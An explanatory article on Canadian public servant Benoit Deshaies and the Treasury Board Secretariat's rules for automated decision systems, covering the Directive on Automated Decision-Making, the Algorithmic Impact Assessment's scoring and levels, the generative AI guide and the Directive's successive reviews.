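# Benoit Deshaies and artificial intelligence policy at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat

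## Who is Benoit Deshaies, and how did he come to lead federal AI policy work?

Benoit Deshaies is a Canadian public servant who led the team in charge of the federal government's rules on automated decision-making from 2021 or earlier until at least February 2024. He led it at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) in Ottawa, first as acting Director of Data and Artificial Intelligence and later as Director of Responsible Data and Artificial Intelligence. Most public information about his career comes from conference programmes, one press interview and an acknowledgements page, and almost none of it covers the years before 2021.

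### Where his team sat in government

The Treasury Board is a committee of federal cabinet ministers that oversees how the government manages its money, staff and administration. TBS is the department that works for that committee. Its officials write the policies and directives that other departments have to follow. Most Canadians never deal with TBS, because it affects them through the departments that serve them, such as the one that processes visas.

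Inside TBS, the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO) directs federal policy on technology, data, service and AI. The Chief Information Officer of Canada heads it. Catherine Luelo held that job in February 2022, according to Statistics Canada and Canada School of Public Service's *Data Conference 2022 Agenda* (2022).

The Chief Data Officer of Canada focuses more narrowly on how the government as a whole governs, shares and uses its data. Many departments have their own chief data officers, so part of the national job is getting them to follow common rules. In April 2023, TBS set out a shared direction for them in its *2023–2026 Data Strategy for the Federal Public Service* (2023). Stephen Burt was the Chief Data Officer of Canada in February 2024. The Canada School of Public Service (2024), which trains federal employees, also listed him as Assistant Deputy Minister of Data and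 Digital Policy at TBS.

Burt's second title helps show where Deshaies ranks. A deputy minister is normally the top official of a Canadian department, with assistant deputy ministers below. Directors rank below them, usually with at least one more layer of executives in between. A director at TBS can run the team that drafts and maintains a set of rules, and can have a good deal of influence over their content, but the rules are issued under the authority of ministers.

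Two of those rules come up throughout his career. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive) sets requirements for federal institutions that use AI or other automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. These are official decisions, made under legal powers, that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is the online questionnaire that goes with the Directive. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on the government's own wiki, GCWiki, says the AIA is meant to help departments understand and manage the risks of such systems.

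### The years before 2021

The only information about his education comes from Statistics Canada and Canada School of Public Service's *Data Conference 2022 Speakers* (2022), which states that he studied computer science at Carleton University in Ottawa. His entry doesn't specify a degree, level or year, and it describes his duties at TBS but lists no earlier employer. Some other speakers' entries give more detail. Burt's includes a history degree from the University of Ottawa and a master's in public administration from Queen's. The entry for Sevgui Erman, the Statistics Canada data scientist who moderated Deshaies's session, lists jobs at Ericsson and Nortel.

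This gap matters because the Directive dates from those years. Deshaies was in charge of it in 2021, but the evidence suggests that other people created it. *Bots in the bureaucracy* (Reevely, 2021), an article for the Canadian business news site The Logic, describes Ashley Casovan as instrumental in producing the Directive while she was director of data architecture and innovation at TBS.

Casovan's account, as Reevely reports it, starts in early 2018, when the immigration department was considering an automated system to clear a large backlog of visa applications from students in China. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, warned in a report that such tools could lead to serious human rights breaches in immigration and refugee cases, and it called for a binding government-wide standard. Casovan also pointed to Phoenix, the federal pay system, which had merged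 old software and complicated rules into one central system that did not work, leaving public servants wary of large automation projects. Canada and France were meanwhile promoting work on government use of AI at the G7. These circumstances made it a good time to write rules, and on 4 March 2019 Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board and Minister of Digital Government, launched the Directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced the launch in *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019).

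Deshaies does not appear in Reevely's account of these events. He may have been a junior member of Casovan's team or worked elsewhere. It is also unclear whether he took over Casovan's job when she left government. Her title covered "data architecture and innovation" and his covered "data and artificial intelligence", which could be two names for the same post or two different posts.

### Acting director, 2021 to 2022

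His earliest dated title is acting director of data and artificial intelligence at TBS, which appears in Reevely's article in The Logic of 19 August 2021. Reevely had interviewed him shortly before that year's federal election campaign began.

Deshaies was probably already working on the Directive by the spring of 2021, though not necessarily as acting director yet. Reevely mentions that he had "recently" written a plain-language summary of it for the government's data scientists. Two Statistics Canada employees, Bosa and Beaucage (2021), in *Responsible use of machine learning at Statistics Canada*, cite an article on the Directive called "Responsible Use of Automated Decision Systems in the Federal Government". It appeared in the June 2021 newsletter of the Data Science Network for the Federal Public Service, which is for the same readers. Bosa and Beaucage credit the article to the network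 and name no individual, but its subject, audience and date match Reevely's description so well that Deshaies very probably wrote it, alone or with colleagues.

Such an explanation was useful at the time because few people in government had any experience of the rules. Bosa and Beaucage note that Statistics Canada had not yet had to comply with the Directive, since its machine learning projects produced statistics, not decisions about particular people or businesses. Other departments had made little use of the Directive during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reevely found that by August 2021, when the policy was more than two years old, two systems had been through the formal assessment. One was an immigration tool, in use since April, that helped process applications from the spouses of Canadian residents. The other was a much simpler program that looked at access-to-information requests and pointed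 out related material the government had already released. Casovan told Reevely she was disappointed that there were so few. Deshaies, who had taken on the policy, expected many more as departments came out of the pandemic.

In the Canadian public service, an acting appointment is a temporary move into a position that would count as a promotion if it were permanent. The employee keeps a claim on the lower job, so Deshaies was already a federal employee before he became acting director, and his permanent position was below director level. Which position it was, and whether it was at TBS, is unknown. Director is usually the first executive rank, so this may have been his first executive job, but that is a guess.

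Acting appointments were common around Deshaies, including at higher levels, so the word "acting" does not suggest that anyone doubted him. The agenda for the February 2022 Statistics Canada and Canada School of Public Service conference lists Sonya Read as acting assistant secretary for Digital Policy and Services, a senior post within the OCIO. Marc Brouillard, another speaker at the conference, had earlier served as acting Chief Information Officer of Canada.

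Deshaies was still acting director on 23 February 2022, when he sat on a panel about responsible AI at the same conference. His biography for the event describes him as directing "the development of" the Directive and the AIA. Both were already in force, so "development" must mean maintaining and revising them, which he was also about to do. With his colleagues Omar Bitar and Dawn Hall, he signed the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which preceded the 2023 amendments.

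### New names and new superiors, 2022 to 2024

The office around Deshaies changed during 2022. In February, Luelo had been in government for about seven months, according to the transcript of a conference conversation, Statistics Canada and Canada School of Public Service's *Rôle des données et la numérisation du gouvernement* (2022). Burt was still at the Department of National Defence that month, as assistant deputy minister for data, innovation and analytics, and had led the creation of a council of chief data officers from across government. He moved to TBS as Chief Data Officer of Canada sometime between then and 15 September, when he used that title at an event on information and data, transcribed in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat and Canada School of Public Service's *Rassembler information et données* (2022).

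Deshaies's title had changed by September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Government Science* (Cvetkova and Moore, 2023), a discussion paper for the Institute on Governance in Ottawa, lists him among its six reviewers as "Director, Responsible Data and Artificial Intelligence" in the OCIO. He was the only reviewer from the department that writes the government-wide rules; the other five came from science, health, communications and procurement bodies. The paper has a section on the Directive, and he was an obvious person to check it, but the acknowledgement lists the reviewers without describing their contributions, so what he changed is unknown.

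Since February 2022, his title had lost "Acting" and gained "Responsible". An acknowledgements page is weak evidence that he was no longer acting director, since people often leave "acting" out of such lists. But the word is also missing from his biography five months later, so he had most likely become permanent director by the autumn of 2023. The date of that appointment is not public, and neither is the reason for adding "Responsible". "Responsible data" might mean that the team had taken on data ethics work, or someone might only have wanted a title closer to what the team already did.

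Transport Canada and Canada School of Public Service's *GC Data Conference 2024/speakers* (2024) has the later biography, written for a conference on 21 and 22 February 2024. It again lists him as Director, Responsible Data and Artificial Intelligence, but in the Office of the Chief Data Officer of Canada, whereas Cvetkova and Moore had placed him in the OCIO. He probably had not transferred. Digital policy belonged to the OCIO in 2022, and in 2024 Burt was both Chief Data Officer and responsible for data and digital policy. The simplest explanation is that the Chief Data Officer's office was part of the OCIO, and one biography named the larger unit and the other the smaller. If so, the change for Deshaies was that his superior had a more visible title.

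The one addition to his duties was the government's guide on the use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), which his team now published along with the Directive and the AIA. The 2022 biography did not mention such tools. The 2024 biography attributes the guide to his team and the oversight of the Directive and the AIA to him personally.

### After February 2024

That conference is the last dated evidence of his job. It is unclear whether he was still director in 2025 or is today, and the title is almost three years old, too old to justify calling him the current director.

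By August 2025, TBS had developed an AI strategy for the whole federal public service and was presenting it alongside its advice on generative AI (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). No source connects the director of responsible data and AI with that strategy, though his role suggests he may have been involved.

His unit may also have been reorganised. An undated speaker biography in Global Government Forum's *Responsible AI in Government* places a different TBS director, who manages the government's open data portal, in a "Privacy and Responsible Data team". That team could be a successor to Deshaies's group, created by separating responsible data from AI or joining it to privacy. It could equally be a neighbouring team that already existed. There is no good way to tell which without a date for the biography or an organisation chart.

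## How do the rules his team oversaw work?

The Directive requires federal departments to assess an automated decision system before using it, and to apply more safeguards the more its decisions could affect people. It took effect on 1 April 2019, four weeks after its launch, and departments had a year to comply. The Treasury Board issued it under the same authority as its Policy on Service and Digital, which covers how departments run their services and technology (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024).

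Departments have to follow the Directive, but it is not a law. Mabkhout, in a French-language legal article that uses the Directive as its example, notes that government directives guide how officials use their discretion without being truly legally binding. So someone refused a benefit probably could not win in court just by proving the department skipped its AIA. They would need to show a legal fault, such as an unfair process, though the missing AIA might help them show it.

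### Which systems it covers

About 97 federal institutions have to comply with the Directive, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The biggest exception is the Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with nearly every adult in the country but is excluded because of the law that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, although National Defence has to comply. Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, are exempt too, but they can agree with TBS to adopt the Directive's requirements.

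The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older systems that the department has since changed significantly. A security patch doesn't count as a significant change, but using the system on a new group of clients does.

The system must also play some part in an administrative decision about a client. Clients include businesses, people outside Canada and the government's own employees, so the Directive covers a tool that screens résumés for public service jobs. It applies even when an official makes the final decision and the software only provides a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file.

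The rules apply to software that replaces or assists human judgment, whether or not it uses AI. They cover, for example, a program that sorts applications by complexity using criteria it generated. They don't cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation clearly sets that age limit, since it only applies a fixed criterion. It will sometimes be hard to tell whether a program is covered, because officials also use judgment when they turn a vague rule into code, and the government's guide treats rules of that kind as covered.

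Research and testing are exempt as long as the results don't affect real clients, but a small pilot that does affect them has to comply. National security systems are exempt too, but the guide asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

### From questionnaire to impact level

Suppose a department wants a tool that reads applications for a benefit and recommends to an officer whether to approve each one. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the benefit is normally responsible for following the Directive. The department has to consult its lawyers at the concept stage and complete the AIA at the start of the design phase.

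The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers can add up to 169 points. Questions about data (55 points) and the impact of the decision (52) make up nearly two-thirds of that total. The rest of the points come from questions about the project, system, algorithm and type of decision.

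The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) are mostly in plain language. The team must state whether the algorithm will be hard to explain, whether it will keep learning during use, whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long they could last. The mitigation questions cover safeguards such as testing the data for bias, recording every recommendation and letting clients challenge a decision. They are worth up to 77 points, including 10 for consulting people inside and outside government.

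The two totals combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the final score is the raw risk score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the final score is the raw risk score minus 15%, or raw score × 0.85.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75% and level IV from 76% to 100%.

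If the benefits tool gets 98 risk points, or 58% of 169, it would fall in level III. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so 62 mitigation points would qualify it for the deduction. That would lower its score to 98 × 0.85 = 83.3 points, or 49.3%, and move it to level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay in level III.

The bands also have small gaps between them. A score of 85 points is 50.3%, which falls between levels II and III, and the official page gives no rounding rule.

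### What each level requires

The drop matters because the level determines many of the department's duties. The table gives the main duties from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government published the latest known amendments to the Directive in June 2025, as the Secretariat reported that August. The May 2026 AIA page has the same four levels, and peer review and human involvement still depend on them.

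| Duty (April 2023) | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of the system | Same as level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
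| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At level II, the benefits tool needs a review by at least one qualified expert before launch. The expert can be someone from another government body, a university or a non-governmental organisation, or a contractor the department pays. The department has to publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. Alternatively, it can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

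It must also test the data and the model for bias, then complete the AIA a second time to check that the answers match what the team built. The final version goes on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data, in English and French. One record there, from August 2025, covers the facial recognition that the immigration department uses to check identities and detect fraud in the passport program.

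Once the tool is running, the department must tell applicants that an automated system is involved, through every channel the service uses, including mail and telephone. If the system contributes to a refusal, the department must explain to the applicant what the system did, what data it used and the main reasons for the decision. It must also tell the applicant how to challenge the decision, if there is a way to do so. The department has to monitor the results on a schedule and publish information on how well the system works. In November 2024 the government proposed that departments also record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system.

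Monitoring and recourse apply at every level, but dropping from level III to level II removes other protections, most importantly the Directive's requirement that a human make the decision. An officer would still decide each application if the department kept its original design. If the department later wanted the tool to decide alone, it would have to update the AIA because the tool's function would have changed. The new score might be higher, or it might still fall within level II.

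### What the deduction rewards, and where self-scoring can go wrong

The 15% deduction gives teams a reason to plan safeguards early, when features like an audit trail cost little to build in. That aim is sensible, and good safeguards make wrong decisions less likely. But the deduction is all or nothing. A system gets no deduction until it has 62 mitigation points, when it gets the full 15%, which can move it down a whole level. The 15 points available beyond that don't increase the deduction.

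It also gives departments some credit for things they have to do anyway. The mitigation questions cover bias testing, monitoring and recourse, all of which the Directive requires at every level. A team can reach 62 without consulting anyone, because it loses only 10 points and 67 remain available for other measures.

The deduction has the most effect on the riskiest systems, because 15% of a higher score is more points. It can move a system from level II to level I only if the raw score is about 29% or less, but it can move one from level III to level II with a raw score of almost 59%, and from level IV to level III with one of 88%. Under the 2023 text, a department whose system dropped from level IV to level III would no longer need the Treasury Board's approval. Lowering the level this way is hard to justify if the level is supposed to reflect how seriously a decision affects people, because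 losing a benefit by mistake does the same damage however good the department's records are.

The department also scores itself, and it has an interest in a low result. Many questions take a yes or no answer. For others, the team rates the effect of its own decisions on people's rights, health or finances, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explains its choice. Two honest teams could easily rate the same system differently.

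Many of the mitigation questions in the design phase begin with "Will you", so a team can earn points for promises. The second AIA is meant to correct this by covering what the team has done. By then, though, the department has planned the project around the first result and may be reluctant to accept a higher level.

Another problem is that, under the official instructions, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. A team that never looked into how long the harm from a wrong decision might last can end up with a lower risk score than a team that found it could last for years.

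There are some checks on the answers departments give. TBS helps with the answers and oversees compliance, departments have to be ready to show evidence, and anyone can read the published result. Outside experts are probably best placed to notice a bad answer, but peer review starts only at level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. If a department's wrong answers put a system in level I, those experts therefore don't review it.

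Level I can include systems in important programs. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model in Employment Insurance, the federal program for people who lose their jobs, give it level I with a raw score of 30. That level may well be right, since the model helps officers focus on the claims that need attention, and staff randomly check claims where it predicts no change in benefits. But the score came from an older questionnaire, so it isn't directly comparable with today's scores, which are out of 169. The TBS team has changed the questions and scoring over the years and calls the AIA a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

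### The guide on generative AI

Generative AI made the question of scope more pressing, because any employee with a chatbot could now summarise a client's file. TBS issued its guide on generative AI in the autumn of 2023 and updated it the following winter. Deshaies led the Responsible Data and AI team at the time of both versions, and TBS slides on the guide list that team as the contact for questions.

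The second version, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, encourages departments to try these tools, starting with low-risk tasks such as an email inviting colleagues to a team event. It treats a public chatbot or a summary of client information as higher risk. Its advice follows six principles with the acronym "FASTER":

- Fair: check that content doesn't spread bias, and respect human rights and fair process.
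- Accountable: take responsibility for what the tool produces, including its accuracy.
- Secure: use tools that are safe enough for the information involved, and protect personal data.
- Transparent: tell people when they are dealing with AI or reading something it wrote.
- Educated: learn what the tools do well and badly, and how to write good prompts.
- Relevant: use them only where they help, and consider their environmental cost.

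The principles are broad, and a department could claim to follow most of them without changing much. The guide is more useful where it is specific. It warns that generative AI may be unsuitable for administrative decisions because it is hard to explain how a model reached its answer. It also notes that some suppliers forbid such uses. When TBS wrote the second version, OpenAI's terms prohibited decisions about credit, employment, public assistance and migration, among other things.

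The guide is advice, mostly about what departments "should" do, and ignoring a "should" carries no penalty comparable to those under the Directive. The Directive assigns duties to a named senior official, and a department that can't meet one of these duties has to apply to a government review board for an exception. The Directive's 2023 text also allowed the Treasury Board to respond to non-compliance with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the main law on how the federal government manages its money.

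Some of the guide's instructions are nonetheless mandatory because they restate rules from elsewhere. Public servants must not enter personal information into public chatbots, since that would be an unlawful disclosure. The Directive still applies in full to any generative tool that helps an officer decide a case.

TBS has kept adding guidance as the technology changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that can carry out tasks as well as produce text. The Directive's definition of an automated decision system is broad enough to include these agents whenever they help make an administrative decision.

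## What did the review he co-wrote find, and what changed afterwards?

The most substantial document with Deshaies's name on it is the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 24-page report he wrote with two colleagues, Bitar and Hall. In this review, the third since 2019, they concluded that the Directive left out federal employees and was vague about several of its safeguards. In April 2023, the government adopted nearly everything they recommended, though often in different words.

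The review is undated, but it cites a government document from January 2022 and refers to New York City's 2021 law on hiring software as passed "last year", so the authors must have finished it in 2022. It doesn't show who wrote which part. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a World Privacy Forum article based partly on a March 2024 interview with Deshaies and Hall, Kaye (2024) says that Deshaies handles the technical side of the AIA and Hall handles policy. They may have split the work the same way two years earlier. Kaye also says that Deshaies was still director that March and had worked in government IT and machine learning before he joined TBS.

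Deshaies and his co-authors state in a footnote on the first page that the review gives only their policy team's position and isn't the official view of the Government of Canada. They wrote it as a basis for consultations and included draft wording for each change they wanted.

### Federal employees and hiring tools

Their main criticism was that the Directive applied only to "external services", such as passports and Employment Insurance. It left out staffing, pay, security screening and other services that the government provides to its own workers. If software helped reject someone for a federal job, the Directive didn't require the department to tell them or explain why.

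Bitar and colleagues described a recent campaign to make the senior ranks of the public service more diverse, in which automated systems shortlisted candidates based on behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies. Their references include a National Defence report on recruiting executives from visible minorities, and a Globe and Mail story in which the privacy commissioner said the department had skirted federal rules on AI. They also cited Amazon, which trained a hiring system on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and found that it marked down résumés associated with women. They doubted that leaving the final choice to a person would solve the problem, because people tend to treat a computer's output as neutral.

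None of this proves that a federal tool treated a candidate unfairly, but the case for a wider scope didn't depend on such proof because departments were already using these tools and the Directive didn't cover them.

The criticism had also appeared earlier, in an unpublished internal review dated 30 March, which Reevely (2021) reported on in October 2021 in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*. The phrase "damaging public trust" also appears in the third review. The leaked document may have been an early draft of that review or a separate piece of work, but it can't be the finished version, which cites later material.

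A second problem with scope was the word "recommend". The Directive covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, and some departments were unsure whether it applied to tools that did less. A program that only reads the text in a client's documents can still influence the decision. The authors wanted to replace "recommend" with "support".

### Explanations, bias and publication

The 2021 text of the Directive, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021), required "a meaningful explanation" of how and why a decision was made. It didn't define "meaningful". According to Bitar and colleagues, one department could therefore give clients a full account while another gave very little, and departments kept asking the TBS team what to do. They borrowed a solution from France, where a 2017 decree lists what the state must disclose about an automated decision. Their version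 had four parts:

- the role of the system in the decision
- the data it used, and where the data came from
- the criteria it applied to the client's data, and how it processed that data
- its output, with any information needed to interpret it

Another gap was that departments had to test their data for bias before launch but not the model, the part of the system that turns data into a score or recommendation. A model can be biased even if its data is sound, for example because of assumptions its designers built in. Monitoring the results would reveal a biased model only after it had affected people.

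Two other gaps made it harder for outsiders to check a system. Departments did not have to publish the required expert review, and they could commission it after launch. They also had no deadline at the time for publishing the AIA, and some published theirs only after the system was running.

Only five AIAs were public when Deshaies and his co-authors wrote the review, while Shared Services Canada, the government's IT provider, had counted more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many AI projects have nothing to do with administrative decisions and the Directive left out older systems. The authors also blamed the pandemic for the low number, and they thought some departments might not have known about the rules.

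The number of projects also worried them, since some departments seemed to be automating because it was popular. They proposed that the AIA ask what need a system would meet and whether the department had considered doing the work manually. They decided against a formal test of necessity because it would be hard to define and apply consistently. They also discussed letting people opt out of automated decisions, as European data protection law does in some cases, but left the idea for further research.

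### What the government adopted in April 2023

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) revised the proposals before adopting them. Its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a set of slides for consultations that autumn, already includes several changes. The table compares the original recommendations with the final text.

| Third review | Directive from April 2023 | Outcome |
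|---|---|---|
| Cover internal services | Covers decisions about any client, with no limit to external services | Accepted, reworded |
| Cover systems that "support" a decision | Covers systems that make a decision "or a related assessment" | Altered |
| Refer to "clients" instead of "Canadians" | Refers to clients and also to "Canadian society" | Accepted and extended |
| Define an explanation by four criteria | Uses similar criteria, and adds a justification of the decision at levels II to IV | Accepted and extended |
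| Test models for bias | Requires it | Accepted |
| Keep data traceable and protected, and dispose of it properly | Requires this, and lawful collection and use | Accepted and extended |
| Publish a summary of the peer review before launch | Requires the full review or a summary before launch | Accepted, with a choice |
| Publish the AIA before launch | Requires it | Accepted |
| Ask in the AIA why the department wants to automate | Adds questions on this to the AIA | Accepted, reworded |
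| Describe backup plans in the terms of federal security policy | Does so | Accepted |
| Review the Directive every two years, or when the Chief Information Officer asks | Does so | Accepted |

The government dropped none of the recommendations, a good result for a document that officially represented only one team's views. But most of the proposals were modest. They clarified duties that departments already had, or required departments to publish work they were already doing. The wider scope was the main exception. The review did not propose an opt-out, which would have been much more difficult and might have needed a new law.

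TBS also made changes that weren't in the review. The most important was a requirement that systems at level II and above undergo a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for checking how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds and so on. Another was a new AIA question about risks to people with disabilities. The slides don't show who suggested either change.

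While revising the AIA, TBS also found a mistake in it. Two questions gave more risk points to partial automation than to full automation, so a tool that helped an officer could score higher than one that replaced the officer. TBS proposed replacing both with a single question.

Catherine Luelo, then Chief Information Officer, announced the changes to departments in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The changes took effect on 25 April 2023. New systems had six months to comply and existing ones had a year. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, limits the one-year period to five duties: explanations, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus.

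The wider scope soon led to new AIAs. According to Government of Canada records, TBS published one of its own in February 2024 for a staffing pilot called Knockri, and two months later the procurement department published one for an AI assistant meant to help clear the backlog of federal pay cases.

### Why reviews now come every two years

The original Directive called for a review every six months. Bitar and colleagues thought this was too often, mainly because changing a Treasury Board directive takes so long. The amendments from the first review took over 18 months to finalise, and federal use of AI had changed considerably by the time they came out.

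They had other reasons too. Departments were adopting automated decisions slowly, so little new evidence about how the rules worked emerged in six months. Frequent changes made it hard for departments to plan. The team always had one or two reviews under way, which left less time to help departments follow the rules.

Deshaies and his co-authors had an interest in this, since they were asking for less work of one kind. But the dates support their case, because the six-month rule had already failed in practice. It would have required eight reviews between April 2019 and April 2023, and TBS was only finishing its third.

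With the longer interval, a gap discovered just after one review may last more than two years. The next amendments came in June 2025, 26 months after the previous ones. Chatbots became common in offices during that time, and TBS responded with its guide on generative AI instead of amending the Directive. The Chief Information Officer can order an early review, but there is no sign that this happened. Two years still seems the better choice, because TBS kept missing the shorter deadline, so the rules weren't changing any faster under it, and the team could use the time saved to help departments comply.

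### The fourth review and the 2025 amendments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat started the next review in the summer of 2024 and took comments until 8 January 2025. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists no authors. The government's wiki page listed the Responsible Data and AI team as the contact, but no source shows that Deshaies worked on this review or still led the team.

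The third review had mostly tried to make the rules clearer and broader, while this one focused more on whether departments were following them. TBS proposed that a senior official in each department approve both the AIA and a summary of how the system met the Directive's requirements. The department would send that summary to TBS before launch, and TBS would publish an annual overview. Other proposals would have made departments test systems for accuracy and possible human rights violations, and ended the exemption for agents of Parliament.

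TBS also proposed listing unacceptable uses of AI in a separate directive. The examples included scoring people on their social behaviour, inferring emotions to judge someone's skills without human oversight, and taking police action based only on a predicted crime score.

One of the proposals would have removed the rule on backup plans, which the third review had reworded two years earlier, because TBS now considered it a duplicate of security policy. Another would have removed the duty to release source code that the government owns, because TBS no longer required this for any other government software. Removing that duty would make the rules more consistent, but outsiders would lose a way to find errors in a system.

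At least one outside group, AIGS Canada, wanted much more. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it called for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It modelled its proposal on nuclear power and aviation. That standard might make sense for an advanced AI system making very serious decisions, but it would be excessive for a program that sorts routine applications.

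The government amended the Directive in June 2025. *Canada's AI & Data Leadership for a Trusted Digital Future*, a conference presentation by the Chief Data Officer (Oliveira, 2026), summarizes the changes as more senior accountability, stronger testing and monitoring, and "richer impact questions". The AIA now has 106 risk and mitigation questions, up from the 85 listed on an earlier Government of Canada page (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation). Departments must also approve, review and update their AIAs, as TBS had proposed.

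It is less clear what happened to the other proposals. The Government of Canada's guide on scope treats agents of Parliament as exempt, so TBS probably abandoned the proposal to cover them, unless the guide is older than the amendments. It is also unclear whether TBS adopted the proposed bans.

### The public AI register

In November 2025 the government launched a public register of its AI systems, with more than 400 from 42 institutions, according to Oliveira. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *AI in the Public Service* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, describes it as a list of where and how federal institutions use or test AI. No source connects Deshaies with the register.

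The register is much broader than the Directive. It includes tools that make no decisions about anyone, such as an assistant that answers public servants' questions about travel expenses. On the OECD's website, the government describes the first version as a "minimum viable product" put together from existing sources, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. That version could easily have left out a system that appeared in none of those sources.

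### How many assessments there are, and whether departments comply

The number of published AIAs has grown slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early article on the AIA, cites a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one, from the Treasury Board itself. The count reached five by the third review and 22 by August 2024, when Kaye published the latest available total. Nearly half of the 22 came from the immigration department. Departments have published more since then, including one in March 2026 for an assistant that helps with federal pay (Government of Canada, *GC HR and Pay*, 2026).

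Most of the 400 systems in the register may not need an AIA, so having only 22 AIAs doesn't mean that departments are ignoring the rules. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many of the systems make or support administrative decisions, and there is no public figure for that.

The other evidence on compliance is mixed. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) had never disciplined anyone under the Directive, although the possible penalties included fines for individuals. In November 2023 Matthew Green, a member of Parliament, asked every department for its AIAs, any findings of non-compliance and the consequences. The record on openparliament.ca (2023) includes his question but no answer. A year later, one of TBS's stated goals for the fourth review was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that it hadn't been verifying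 compliance well enough.

Deshaies told Kaye that the AIAs had improved over five years but varied in quality. IT departments had often done the early ones, and he thought technical staff without a background in law or social effects might not be equipped to do them. He said AIAs tended to be better when departments worked with his team, but nothing required them to.

Kaye also found a case where the published documents were useful to the people affected. The immigration department had released the Gender-based Analysis Plus for a tool that sorts applications to its international youth work program. The Directive requires departments to complete that analysis but not to publish it. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the AIA process, called the release "unheard of". Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool classified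 applicants.

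## What has Deshaies argued in public about governing automated decisions?

Deshaies has argued that governments should judge an automated system by its effects on people in a particular setting, and that a binding rule should require them to do so publicly before launch. He made the case most fully on 27 April 2022, at an online meeting of the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, an informal group of members of both houses of Parliament. The transcript appears in the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*. He said there that his team would consult experts on the Directive "in the coming weeks", which fits the date because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Troisième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décisions automatisée* (2022) also puts the start of that consultation in April 2022.

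The chair, Lord Tim Clement-Jones, had based his private member's bill on the Canadian Directive. Deshaies's fellow speakers were Brittany Smith of Data & Society, an American research organisation, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and Anna Thomas, who directed the Institute for the Future of Work. All of them supported mandatory impact assessments and differed mostly over what else the law should require.

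In February 2022, Statistics Canada and the Canada School of Public Service put Deshaies on a panel called "Building the future with responsible Artificial Intelligence", with Foteini Agrafioti, the chief science officer of the bank RBC, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. The School also listed him on an undated panel about AI policy and ethics. Neither panel seems to have a public transcript. His other recorded views come from two interviews, in 2021 and 2024.

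### Why safeguards should depend on the setting

Deshaies told the parliamentary group that the same algorithm can have "vastly different impacts" depending on where it is used. A program that flags incomplete forms, for instance, might slightly delay someone's rebate but cause a refugee claimant to miss a deadline. Because rating the program alone would not capture that difference, he wanted departments to ask about the effects of each decision, including whether they concern a person's freedom, health or income, and whether the people affected are vulnerable.

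He had given Reevely examples the year before. Deciding whether someone gets a $3 rebate on an energy-efficient light bulb would be level I, while visa or imprisonment decisions could be level III or IV. Putting the light bulb program through the checks a prison system needs would waste everyone's time.

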